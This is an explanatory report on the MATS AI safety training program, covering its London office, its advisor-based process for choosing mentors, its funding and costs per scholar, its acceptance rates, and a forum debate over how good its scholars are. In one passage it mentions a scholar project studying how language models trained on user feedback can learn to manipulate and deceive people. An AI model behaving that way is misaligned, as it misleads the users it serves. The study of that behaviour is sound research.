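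MATS's London staff has grown with the extension. By November 2026, its staff page listed at least eight research managers in London, up from two in spring 2024. One of the current managers had been a scholar in cohort 8.0 and its extension. MATS also had people in London to run the office, organize the extension and look after scholars' wellbeing.

LISA is at a different address, 25 Holywell Row, according to the Charity Commission's *Contact information SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. It is unclear exactly when MATS moved out. An undated LISA strategy overview includes MATS among the programs in its research center, and MATS's guidance for winter 2026 refers to "our London office", which could mean either place. Some scholars may still use LISA, because MATS also has access to partners' offices.

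MATS and LISA remain close. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists Kidd as a LISA trustee. Connor Campbell, a MATS board member, also became a LISA trustee in March 2026.

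## Summer 2024 and winter 2024–25: more mentors and a formal way of choosing them

MATS began its largest cohort so far, the summer 2024 program (MATS 6.0), while the scholars in extension 5.1 were finishing their papers. The new cohort had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors, according to *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*, MATS's profile of a mathematician who took part. The winter cohort before it had 63 scholars and at most 23 mentors. The main phase again lasted ten weeks.

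Earlier in 2024, it wasn't clear that the program would grow. Kidd wrote that MATS had 1,220 applicants for the summer, almost three times as many as for the winter, and expected to accept 3% to 5% of them, or 37 to 61 scholars. He was asking for donations at the time and expected to raise less than his ideal program would cost, but he later announced that the summer program needed no more money. If about 90 applicants got in, the acceptance rate was about 7%, and extra funding is the most likely reason it was higher than Kidd had expected.

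The cohort also included at least four governance mentors. MATS had promised at least two when it announced the trial. Most of the research was still technical. One project, on how language models trained on user feedback can learn to manipulate and deceive people, was accepted to workshops at NeurIPS.

### A charity of its own

Before 2024, MATS relied on a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and manages money for a project. MATS's *Financial Transparency* names the sponsor as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). MATS is now itself a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so American donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

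Rapoport's profile dates the incorporation to the summer 2024 cohort, but it almost certainly happened earlier. MATS's documents include a tax notice for 2023, and the first gift it lists, $1,000 from BERI, arrived on January 29, 2024. The profile is also unreliable about other dates. It credits the summer cohort with contributions to a paper that won a best-paper award at ICML, a machine-learning conference, that July. Conferences choose papers months in advance, so any MATS scholars who worked on it were probably from an earlier cohort. The profile's figures for scholars and mentors are round numbers and are best treated as approximate.

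The change made it simpler to give money to MATS. Before the summer cohort, a donor named Craig Falls asked on the crowdfunding site Manifund whether MATS was a 501(c)(3). Austin Chen of Manifund wasn't sure, and Falls eventually learned that he could donate through BERI and mention MATS. By June 2024, grantmakers could pay MATS directly. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* describes one such grant, which supported cohorts 6.0 and 7.0. Some of the program's money still went to the organization that paid scholars' stipends. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support* describes a grant made to that organization a month earlier for the same two cohorts.

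### More mentors than places

In summer 2023, MATS turned away only about two people who wanted to be mentors. For winter 2024–25 (MATS 7.0), 87 people applied to be mentors, more than the 69 MATS had supported in total by November 2024. The applicants expected to take 223 scholars between them, but MATS had about 80 places.

Money may not have been the main limit this time. In its call for scholars that September, MATS said it was "currently not funding constrained" for the winter, which probably meant it could pay for the cohort it had planned. It is unclear why it planned for slightly fewer scholars than it had in the summer.

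Until then, MATS's executives had chosen the mentors themselves, based on a form that candidates filled in. Rocket and colleagues list six things they considered:

- how much the research might reduce the risk of catastrophe
- what trusted experts thought of the person and the research
- whether the research might open up a new approach to the problem
- the person's experience of research and mentoring
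- what the person would do without MATS
- how supporting the person would affect the wider field.

This list covers more than research ability. A mentor with a steady supply of good university students, for example, might gain little from MATS. The executives also thought that each mentor's value depended on who else was chosen, since two research agendas can complement each other or overlap. They therefore couldn't simply rank the candidates and take the best ones.

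In the same retrospective, MATS promised to set up an advisory board of senior researchers to improve its decisions and be accountable to more people. When the number of prospective mentors for the winter had reached 78, Kidd announced that he had a team of advisors in place.

### How the selection worked

MATS explained the new process in a post written mainly by Daniel Filan, a staff member. Would-be mentors first described their field, their experience, the projects they might supervise and how many scholars they expected to take.

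MATS listed about 100 candidate advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. The 12 came from safety nonprofits, the safety teams of frontier labs, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Most worked in several areas. Six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), six on interpretability, five on tests of whether models are aligned, and five on governance, national security or information security. Only three worked in the more theoretical areas, one of them on agent foundations.

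Most advisors couldn't rate all 87 applicants, so they concentrated on people in their own areas. They gave each applicant they rated an overall score from 1 to 10 and could state their confidence in it. They could also suggest a minimum and an ideal number of scholars, declare any conflict of interest and write notes. Every applicant received ratings from at least three advisors, except one who applied late and received only one. The median number of ratings per applicant was four.

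MATS then averaged the scores, taking confidence and conflicts of interest into account. It generally accepted anyone with an average of 7 or more. It also accepted some people with averages between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its 12 advisors might be biased. In neglected areas, it gave particular attention to the scores of advisors who specialized in them. For borderline cases, it read the advisors' notes.

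MATS chose the cut-offs partly to end up with about 80 scholars, so a score of 7 wasn't a fixed standard of quality. In a larger program, the same score might have been more than enough.

MATS then decided how many scholars each mentor could have, using the advisors' scores and suggestions and, for returning mentors, ratings from their research managers and former scholars. These ratings were the main evidence MATS used about a person's mentoring, as opposed to their research.

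Some mentors then took fewer scholars than MATS had offered them. MATS gave the spare places to other mentors and added more mentors from its waiting list, but still finished with 77 scholars instead of 80, which is surprising given that the mentors who applied had asked for 223. This suggests that the mentors MATS most wanted still had little time, even though plenty of mentors had volunteered.

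MATS also made one exception by accepting someone who had expressed interest after the date by which it expected to have settled the numbers, because that person was very prominent in AI safety.

### An invented example

Suppose an economist who studies how AI systems bargain with one another applies to be a mentor for the first time and asks for four scholars. Four advisors rate her:

| Advisor | Score | Confidence | Ideal number of scholars |
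|---|---|---|---|
| Former co-author, who declares a conflict | 9 | High | 4 |
| Specialist in cooperation between AI systems | 8 | High | 3 |
| Governance researcher | 7 | Medium | 2 |
| Interpretability researcher | 5 | Low | 1 |

The average of all four scores is 7.25, which would be enough to get her in. But if MATS ignores the co-author's score, her average falls to 6.7, in the range where acceptance is a matter of judgment. MATS hasn't published a formula for weighing scores, so the real result might differ slightly.

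MATS accepts her, partly because few people in the program work on her subject. It also helps that the advisor who knows the subject best gave her an 8, while the lowest score came from someone who wasn't confident in it. An interpretability researcher with the same average might well have been rejected, because that area had many more applicants.

The three remaining advisors suggested an average of two scholars, and she has no ratings from earlier scholars to raise or lower that number, so MATS offers her two. A few weeks later, another mentor decides to take fewer people than planned, and MATS offers her a third place. She rereads her applications, finds only two people she wants to supervise, and leaves the third place empty.

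### Who got the places

MATS grouped the mentors into five tracks that winter. Four covered areas from earlier cohorts: evaluations, interpretability, governance and strategy, and oversight and control. The oversight and control mentors included Jan Leike of Anthropic and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. The fifth track, agency, combined mostly theoretical subjects, including agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and how an AI system might learn what people value.

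| Track | Applicants to mentor | Accepted mentors | Scholars | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 24 (31%) | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 17 (22%) | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 18 (23%) | 2.6 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 8 (10%) | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 10 (13%) | 1.7 |
| Total | 86 | 38 | 77 | 2.0 |

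The mentor applicants add up to 86, one fewer than the 87 MATS reports. On these figures, MATS accepted about 44% of them, so it had slightly fewer mentors than in the summer. It also had about 13 fewer scholars.

Interpretability was the most popular area among applicants and the hardest to get into. MATS accepted 29% of interpretability applicants, compared with 61% in oversight and control. A lack of sympathetic advisors is unlikely to be the reason, since half the advisors worked on interpretability. MATS had said after the previous winter that it wanted less interpretability research, and it could act on that when choosing among applicants with middling scores. It hasn't published the scores by track, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the difference came from the advisors and how much from MATS.

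Interpretability accounted for 28% of the applicants and 18% of the mentors, but 23% of the scholars, because its mentors had more scholars each than those in any other track. The list of mentors therefore understates the program's emphasis on interpretability. Even so, its share was much lower than in the previous winter, when it made up about 44% of scholars' research. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the newer one counts scholars by their mentor's track rather than by what they worked on, but a difference this large is probably real.

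The opposite happened in governance, which had 16% of the mentors but only 10% of the scholars. This time MATS took six of 15 applicants, so the shortage of volunteers Kidd had described in the spring no longer explains why governance was so small. The applicants it turned down may have had low scores, and governance researchers may have asked for fewer scholars than other mentors did. The program remained far from the two-thirds share for governance and technical governance that Akash had pointed to at ERA.

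In the winter, the median scholar shared a mentor with two others, up from one in the summer, although the average number of scholars per mentor had fallen slightly. The two measures moved in opposite directions partly because MATS counted two people who supervised the same scholars as one mentor when calculating the median.

### Can outsiders trust the process?

MATS describes its system as a "chain of trust". Its staff choose the advisors, the advisors choose the mentors, the mentors choose the scholars, and the scholars often choose their own projects. MATS keeps some oversight at every stage. The argument is that its staff can't be experts in every kind of AI safety research, so they should leave each decision to people who know more about it. MATS wanted funders and collaborators to be able to trust the results without seeing what any advisor had said about a particular person.

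That winter, each mentor reviewed applications independently, looking mainly at applicants' previous research and their answers to the mentor's own questions. A scholar accepted by several mentors could usually choose between them. MATS later moved this work away from individual streams, as *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* explains, and by cohort 10.0 it reviewed applicants centrally.

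The advisors' scores only partly determined who became a mentor. MATS set the cut-offs, chose among the people with middling scores and made the exception for the prominent latecomer. It had also chosen the advisors, and about 18 of the 30 it invited weren't available. The quality of the selection therefore depended a good deal on MATS's own judgment and on which advisors had time.

MATS's published account gave the advisors' fields and types of employer but not their names. A commenter objected that knowing an advisor had worked at a frontier lab or was interested in AI control was almost useless for judging whether their opinions were any good. The commenter wanted MATS to be much more specific or, ideally, to publish their names, so that particular people would be accountable for the decisions.

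MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent. It compared the process to anonymous peer review and argued that advisors would be more honest if they didn't have to fear reprisals. MATS and its main funders were responsible for keeping the process fair, as editors are at an academic journal. But MATS conceded that it might be able to publish the names without the scores, and said it would discuss this with the advisors.

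The commenter accepted the trade-off and suggested letting each advisor decide whether to be named. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, had done this with the people who recommend its grants. Only a minority agreed to be named, but the commenter thought even a few names helped. The commenter was less convinced by the comparison with journals, because anonymous peer review is fairly recent and, in the commenter's view, doesn't have a great record.

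Both sides had a reasonable point, but they were partly talking about different things. Fear of reprisals is a good reason to keep scores secret, especially in a small field where an advisor may later want a job or a grant from someone they scored low. It is a weaker reason to hide the advisors' names, since a list of 12 people wouldn't show who gave which score. An applicant with only three or four ratings might still guess who gave them, particularly in an area with one specialist.

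MATS later named ten of the 12. The other two asked to remain anonymous. Five of the ten were also on MATS's list of mentors for that winter: Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Marius Hobbhahn and Lee Sharkey. The other five were Michael Aird, Lawrence Chan, Adam Gleave, Lewis Hammond and Alex Lawsen.

The earlier statistics did not show this overlap between advisors and mentors. Impala's *MATS RESEARCH INC*, a profile of the charity, lists Aird as a MATS board member but does not give the date he joined.

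None of this shows that anyone gave unfair scores. The people best able to judge a mentor are often mentors themselves, and MATS required advisors to declare conflicts of interest and didn't count the scores they gave themselves. But mentors were competing for about 80 scholars, and MATS hasn't explained how it treated less obvious conflicts, such as an advisor's rating of a close colleague or of a rival for places. Funders could ask about this only once they knew who the advisors were.

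All ten advised MATS again for summer 2025, when 115 people applied to be mentors. MATS named five new advisors for that round: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Ben Garfinkel, Caspar Oesterheld, Jesse Clifton and Nate Thomas. Clifton and Oesterheld had mentored in the winter 2023–24 cohort.

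## Who paid for the growth, and what a place costs

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, provided most of the money for MATS's growth. It recommends grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, pays for many of them. For several years Open Philanthropy funded MATS one or two cohorts at a time. BERI, and later MATS itself, received money to run the program, and a separate charity, AI Safety Support, received grants and paid scholars' stipends.

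### Grants for one or two cohorts

| Award | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | BERI | $2,641,368 | MATS program |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Winter 2023–24 |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 |
| June 2024 | MATS | $3,382,029 | Summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 |
| October 2024 | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | Extension |
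| December 2024 | MATS | $660,000 | Research expenses, winter 2024–25 |
| March 2025 | MATS, AI Safety Support or both | $2,321,550 | Research expenses, winter 2024–25 |
| May 2025 | MATS | $23,648,000 | Two years of support |

Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* describes the June 2024 award as two grants, which match the payments of $3,000,000 in June and $382,029 in November that MATS lists for that year. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records the parallel award for the same two cohorts. The two awards total about $5.76 million, 41% of which went to AI Safety Support, so MATS's own list of donations leaves out a large part of the program's cost. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2026), an unofficial grant record, lists the October award for an extension.

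Two more awards paid for research by the winter 2024–25 cohort. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* describes the first, for $660,000, which MATS also lists. The second was for $2,321,550, and Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* names MATS as the recipient in one place and AI Safety Support in another. No combination of the payments MATS lists from this funder in 2025 adds up to that amount, so the two organizations may have shared the award.

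The two research awards come to about $39,000 for each of the 77 scholars. Good Ventures doesn't break the amount down, but some of it probably paid for computing power and work during the extension.

### Two years of money at once

The May 2025 award was two and a half times as large as the awards for the previous two cohorts combined. On July 23, 2025, MATS received $11,823,980, which is $20 less than half of that award. MATS lists three other payments from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures in May and September, totaling $8.2 million. MATS doesn't say what they were for, and one of them may be part of the March award.

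Funding by cohort had made planning difficult because MATS has to choose mentors, hire staff and find housing months before the scholars arrive. Uncertainty about money is probably why Kidd's forecast for summer 2024 was so far below the cohort's final size. With two years of funding, MATS can set cohort sizes earlier, hire people for longer than one cohort and sign longer leases.

MATS can also promise scholars longer extensions that overlap with later cohorts. The grant may not be the reason, because MATS first advertised the longer extension two months before the award. However, MATS may already have known that the money was likely.

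### The other donors

MATS publishes the cash donations it has received since it became independent of BERI:

| Donor or intermediary | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | $4,042,029 | $20,011,710 |
| BERI | $1,500,000 | $450,000 |
| Founders Pledge | $584,000 | None listed |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | None listed by name | $289,000 |
| Foresight Institute | $70,000 | None listed |
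| Cooperative AI Foundation | None listed | $68,294 |
| Vanguard Charitable | $44,000 | None listed |
| Schwab Charitable | None listed | $50,000 |
| Tanmay Khattar | None listed | $12,000 |
| Manifund | $8,365 | $10,400 |
| Total | $6,248,394 | $20,891,404 |

On these figures, the main funder's share rose from 65% to 96%, but the 65% for 2024 is almost certainly too low. Open Philanthropy had given BERI $2.6 million for MATS in November 2023, and BERI probably passed some of that on in 2024. If all of BERI's $1.5 million came from Open Philanthropy, the 2024 share was 89%.

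The $584,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, very likely came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes grants for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2024 the fund recommended $639,000 for MATS, including $55,000 it had already awarded, which leaves exactly $584,000.

The Long-Term Future Fund and Craig Falls also supported MATS in 2024, but neither is on the list by name. Both may have given through BERI. Vanguard Charitable and Schwab Charitable manage accounts for individual donors, so the names of the donors behind those two gifts aren't public.

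MATS lists $8,365 from Manifund for 2024, but *Manifold for Charity Inc*, Grantable's profile of Manifund's parent charity, gives $279,583. BERI may have received most of the money on MATS's behalf. In an appeal for the summer 2025 program, Kidd wrote that donations through Manifund had paid for about 11 additional scholars. That would be about $25,000 each if the $279,583 covered all of them, but some of the donations may have come in another year.

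MATS's total for 2024 agrees with its tax filing. Impala lists revenue of $6.3 million, expenses of $2.9 million and net assets of $3.4 million. The expenses are much lower than the program's full cost because AI Safety Support paid some of the bills. MATS also received $1.2 million in the last week of December, just before the winter cohort started. The automated summary on Impala must be wrong that no funder provided half of the revenue, because Impala also lists a grant of more than $4 million.

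MATS lists no cash donations for 2026, only access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro and Codex, which it values at $120,000. The list is probably out of date, since the second half of the two-year grant would have been due around July. There is no sign of a new grant from Coefficient Giving.

Other AI companies have also given credits or research grants. MATS values Anthropic's 2024 credits at $35,000 and Google's 2025 credits at $100,000, both tiny amounts compared with its cash funding. It gives no value for a contribution from Thinking Machines.

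### What scholars receive

MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour in winter 2023–24 because of alumni feedback, according to Rocket and colleagues. The $12,000 that MATS advertised for that winter equals ten 40-hour weeks at the new rate.

The cut saved $4,000 per scholar over ten weeks, or $252,000 for the whole cohort. MATS estimated that this made room for about 18 more scholars, which looks too high because each extra place would then have cost only $14,000, barely more than the stipend. Kidd put the cost at $35,000 per place for summer 2025, and at that rate the saving would have paid for about seven more scholars.

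For more recent cohorts, MATS often gives monthly amounts. It seems to count a month as four weeks, since the $19,200 it offers for summer 2027 is three times the monthly $6,400 for winter 2027. The table uses the same rule.

| Cohort | Main phase | Stipend per week | Total stipend | Computing budget per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 8 weeks | $1,600 | $12,800 | No figure |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 weeks | $1,200 | $12,000 | No figure |
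| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $1,250 | $15,000 | $1,000, later $2,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $1,250 | $12,500 | $2,000 |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $1,600 | $19,200 | Up to $2,000 or $4,000 |
| Summer 2027 | 12 weeks | $1,600 | $19,200 | $2,000 |

Scholars will therefore be back at $40 an hour in 2027, although prices have risen since 2023.

Computing budgets have grown faster than stipends. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* listed $12,000 for twelve weeks, but elsewhere MATS lists $2,000 a week for the same cohort, so it probably doubled the budget after applications opened. In autumn 2026, MATS offered $8,000 a month. For winter 2027, it offers up to $8,000 a month in non-technical tracks and up to $16,000 in technical ones, so a technical scholar could spend $48,000 on computing in twelve weeks, two and a half times the stipend. For summer 2027, MATS lists a single figure of $24,000, and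 it isn't clear whether technical scholars will get more.

### What one more place costs

In his funding appeal for 2026, Kidd wrote that each additional scholar cost $40,800, up from his figure of $35,000 for summer 2025. If the earlier figure assumed a ten-week main phase, like the one the winter before, the weekly cost per scholar had hardly changed, going from $3,500 to $3,400 for a twelve-week program. He wanted to pay for larger summer and winter cohorts, a third cohort in the autumn, and a residency of one to two years for senior researchers.

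Half of the two-year grant is $11,824,000, which would pay for about 290 places a year at $40,800 each. MATS was supporting about 200 scholars a year when Kidd made his appeal, so on these figures alone the grant might cover all of them and about 90 more.

The $40,800 figure is a marginal cost, the extra money MATS has to spend to add one scholar to an existing program. MATS needs its directors, its application system and most of its office whether a cohort has 100 scholars or 101. The average cost is total spending divided by the number of scholars, so it includes a share of these fixed costs. The marginal cost is the relevant figure for a donor who wants to add a scholar, but a funder that pays for the whole program has to cover the average.

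Most of the marginal cost also goes to things a scholar receives directly. In the notice for summer 2026, the stipend and computing budget came to $27,000. That leaves $13,800 of the marginal cost, or $1,150 a week, for housing, food, travel and everything else. The marginal cost can't include an extension, because six months at the same stipend would cost another $32,500.

MATS doesn't publish an average cost, but the grants allow a rough estimate. From May 2024 to March 2025, Open Philanthropy awarded about $9.5 million for two cohorts totaling about 167 scholars, or about $57,000 per scholar. The true average may have been higher, because other donors helped pay for those cohorts, or lower, if MATS didn't spend all the money on them. Even so, it was probably well above the $35,000 Kidd was asking for at the time. If the average was still about 1.6 times the marginal cost in 2026, half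 of the two-year grant would pay for about 180 scholars, slightly fewer than MATS already had.

Kidd's figure works best for small additions. Twenty more scholars in each of two cohorts would cost about $1.6 million. A third cohort is harder to price. MATS has to run another round of applications and may need more staff, but it can use some of the same staff and offices for more of the year, which should reduce the average cost.

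The figure of $40,800 per place will be out of date by 2027. The stipend and computing budget for summer 2027 come to $43,200 per scholar, before housing and meals. If the other costs stay at $13,800, each additional place will cost $57,000, and $11,824,000 would cover about 207 places instead of 290. The cost would be lower if scholars used less than their full computing budget.

### Dependence on one funder

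All the other donors together gave MATS less than $900,000 in 2025. At Kidd's figure for marginal cost, that would pay for about 22 extra scholars but would fall far short of the cost of running a cohort. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in MATS or had less to give, most of the program would have to stop unless another large donor stepped in.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried to reduce this kind of dependence among the organizations it supports. In 2025 it introduced matching pledges, which it pays only if other donors also give. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the aims include bringing in more donors and making recipients more independent. Most of the $548,000 it offered the evaluator METR was a matching pledge, but the $289,000 for MATS included none.

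The fund's own support for MATS also fell by more than half between 2024 and 2025. It hasn't explained why, though its evaluators may have thought other applicants needed the money more. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) suggests another $90,000 for MATS if the fund had $5 million more to distribute, and $220,000 if it had $15 million more. Even with the larger amount, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would still have provided about 95% of MATS's donations.

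Kidd described MATS as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" and presented his appeal as a way to grow faster. He did not suggest that the program was in danger. With a large funder, MATS avoids using a lot of staff time to raise $20 million from dozens of smaller donors, and it could never have grown this quickly on what those donors were giving. Coefficient Giving has also supported the program since its first round.

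A main funder can also influence research without choosing any projects. During the 2024 argument about careers at AI labs, one commenter said funding had skewed heavily toward the kind of research that labs can do. MATS has some protection because it leaves the assessment of mentors largely to outside advisors. Nothing in its account of that process suggests Coefficient Giving picks mentors. But Coefficient Giving decides how large the program can be, and the smaller donors couldn't make up the difference if they disagreed with its decision.

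The two-year grant probably runs out around the middle of 2027. MATS plans to open applications on December 17, 2026, for a cohort that starts on June 1, 2027. Some of those scholars could still be on extensions a year after it ends. To pay for them, MATS will need a renewal, new donors or money left over from earlier grants.

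## Summer 2025 to winter 2026: about 100 scholars a cohort and lower acceptance rates

The summer 2025 cohort (MATS 8.0) was the first to come close to 100 scholars. It had 98 scholars and 57 mentors, up from 77 and 38 the winter before. The main phase again lasted ten weeks and ended on August 22 with a symposium of ten talks and a poster session that covered every project. In its advertisement for the next cohort, MATS reported that participants had rated the summer program 9.4 out of 10 on average and that 75 of the 98 scholars were staying for the extension.

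The next cohort, winter 2026 (MATS 9.0), was smaller, with 87 scholars and more than 50 mentors, and closed with a symposium on March 28 (MATS, 2026). MATS had advertised a twelve-week program, which is consistent with a start in the first days of January. Because the program was two weeks longer than in the summer, the 87 scholars had slightly more research time in total than the summer's 98, about 1,040 scholar-weeks compared with 980.

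In his funding appeal for 2026, Kidd said he hoped to expand the summer and winter programs to 120 scholars each. The winter cohort fell short, though probably not for lack of good applicants. According to *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's admissions data, at least 117 people got offers for that winter. About 30 of them apparently didn't take part.

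### What the acceptance rates measure

In late 2025, Kidd reported in the comments under his post *AI safety undervalues founders* that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first cohort with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The acceptance rate for mentors fell from 100% in summer 2022 to 27% for winter 2026.

The 4.3% acceptance rate is based on everyone who applied to the first stage. Kidd added that the rate was about 7% among people who completed every stage. With 98 scholars, a 4.3% rate implies about 2,280 applicants, but *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists only 1,454 completed applications, so more than a third of the people who started apparently never finished.

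The table uses completed applications from summer 2024 onward. The earlier counts may include some unfinished ones.

| Cohort | Applications | Scholars | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | About 94, implied by the rate | 31 | 33% |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 13% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 15% |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | About 90 | 8% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 77 | 9% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 7% |
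| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 87 | 7% |

On these figures, the acceptance rate fell after summer 2022 and again in summer 2024, and has changed little since. The rate also depends on which numerator is used. At least 117 offers for winter 2026 would be 9% of completed applications.

An acceptance rate can fall because more weak candidates apply, without the admitted scholars being any better. That doesn't seem to be the main explanation here, since the share of applicants educated to doctoral level rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2026. The written summary of the applicant data describes a trend toward less formal education, but the table beside it shows the opposite for these cohorts. When the rate was still about 15%, Kidd wrote that many of the people MATS turned away were already very proficient researchers or engineers.

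MATS can benefit from a larger applicant pool only if it can tell which applicants will do well, and that seems to be hard. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares application data with the ratings that mentors later gave. The data accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings in winter 2024–25, 34% in summer 2025 and 26% in winter 2026. Each estimate comes from fewer than 70 scholars. Much of the remaining variation probably depends on things nobody knows when scholars apply, such as how well the project will go and whether the scholar and mentor will get along.

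The acceptance rate for mentors fell nearly entirely because more people applied, as the number of mentors barely changed between the two cohorts. MATS accepted 57 of 115 applicants, about half, in summer 2025. If it accepted just over 50 for the winter at a rate of 27%, about 190 people must have applied. That agrees with Kidd's statement that mentor applications were growing 2.2-fold a year, since 87 people had applied for the previous winter.

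### Habryka and Kidd on who gets in

In his post, Kidd mainly argued that the AI safety field gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who start organizations or training programs. He acknowledged that he was one of the latter and that many of his claims were "hot takes". He also responded to the objection that faster growth would lower the quality of the field, saying that programs such as MATS could keep their standards high. In the comments, he said that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years.

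Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, thought this was plainly wrong. He found it "very very obvious" that the median participant had been getting worse for several cohorts. He wrote that by the end of the program, half of the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. He allowed that they might be better machine-learning researchers than the early scholars, but thought they would contribute less to the field.

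Kidd answered by citing the acceptance rates, and said that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on the CodeSignal coding test had all consistently improved. He disagreed that half of the scholars couldn't explain the risk. He accepted that they probably spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than scholars had three years earlier, but thought this was good.

Habryka was unimpressed by the acceptance rates because his argument already assumed they would fall. In his view, as MATS becomes more prestigious, it attracts more people who want the prestige, and they learn to look like the candidates it prefers. Jobs in machine learning at AI companies are among the best paid in the world, so many applicants might want MATS mainly as a route to one. He suspected that mentors' ratings had risen because MATS had added mentors who wanted "basically just ML skill" and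 had become good at finding people who had it.

Kidd said this reading of the ratings was basically correct. More and more mentors cared mainly about carrying out research, which he considered "a feature, not a bug". In MATS's terms, Iterators develop an existing research agenda through experiments, and Connectors define new agendas. Kidd thought the share of strong Connectors had fallen but their number had generally risen as the program grew. He and Habryka therefore disagreed more about whom the field needed than about who was joining MATS. Habryka thought large organizations would always press a training program for people to carry out their plans, and that the field was also short of people who could decide what those plans should be.

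Kidd also expected demand to shift. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that MATS sponsors, he said AI coding agents were starting to lower the engineering barrier to research. If these agents take over more of the Iterators' work, mentors may value strategic judgment more.

Simon Lermen is the one person in the thread who attended both an early and a recent cohort, in summer 2023 and summer 2025. In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, he guessed that quality had gone down slightly. The earlier cohort had more people who impressed him a lot, but also more who were very incompetent. Some of the 2025 scholars seemed never to have thought about existential risk, though he believed most were very concerned about it. He also recalled that intensely worried participants were the exception in both cohorts, which suggests a smaller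 change than Habryka described.

Another commenter argued that later cohorts were bound to contain more newcomers regardless of the program's prestige, even if every applicant was sincere. The first cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years but had never had a program like this to apply to, and those people had since been through MATS.

### What the ratings show

MATS's own data give neither man much support. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average mentor ratings of 7.20 in summer 2024, 7.34 in winter 2024–25 and 7.16 in summer 2025. Those were the latest three cohorts when Kidd wrote that the ratings had consistently increased, but their averages were flat. The average later rose to 7.52 in winter 2026, and the same paper puts the share of scholars rated 8 or more at 40%, up from 25% in summer 2025. However, one higher-rated cohort is weak evidence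 of a trend, and MATS changed how it collected ratings over time. Kidd may also have been thinking of cohorts before 2024.

The ratings also don't show the steady decline that Habryka described. They combine domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and alignment with the mission, so they should fall if scholars knew and cared much less about the risks. But mentors don't separate these qualities very well. In *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores. A mentor who is pleased with a scholar's experiments will probably rate the scholar's motivation generously too.

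The coding test results are stronger evidence against both arguments. In a random pairing of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, the successful one had the higher CodeSignal score about 70% of the time in winter 2024–25 and summer 2025, and 78% of the time in winter 2026. Yet among the scholars who got in, the scores had almost no connection with mentors' ratings. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Rising CodeSignal scores are therefore poor evidence that scholars are doing better research. The correlations also count against Habryka's suspicion that mentors were rewarding coding ability and little else, because better coders should then have had higher ratings.

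One result in Habryka's favor is that scholars with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for alignment with the mission in winter 2024–25 and summer 2025, with correlations of −0.29 and −0.33. This may partly be a side effect of selection. Applicants with weak coding scores probably needed another strength to get in, such as an obvious commitment to safety, which would tend to produce a negative correlation among those admitted. The correlation was also weaker in winter 2026, at −0.14.

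*Where do MATS alumni go?* reports a survey from the third quarter of 2025 that bears on the prestige argument. When former scholars were asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills and 30 mentioned a stronger résumé. Résumés clearly matter to them, but that doesn't make their motives suspect, because safety organizations read résumés too. The people who chose to answer were probably among the more successful.

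### Shallow projects and quick results

A MATS mentor in the thread cared less than Habryka about whether technical researchers worried about extinction and more about whether they wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works. He thought a large majority of the projects at the latest poster session looked "shallow". He accepted that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months, but saw few projects even heading in that direction.

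He blamed incentives. A mentor might want scholars to spend the summer thinking, but a scholar who needs a job afterward is better off with a project that other people can quickly see and judge. During his own 2017 internship with the researcher Owain Evans, he had mostly sat around thinking about AI safety and had produced only some blog posts, but he believed it had helped him think more deeply later on. For his next MATS stream, he had chosen people who seemed happy to work that way without feeling much pressure to produce something.

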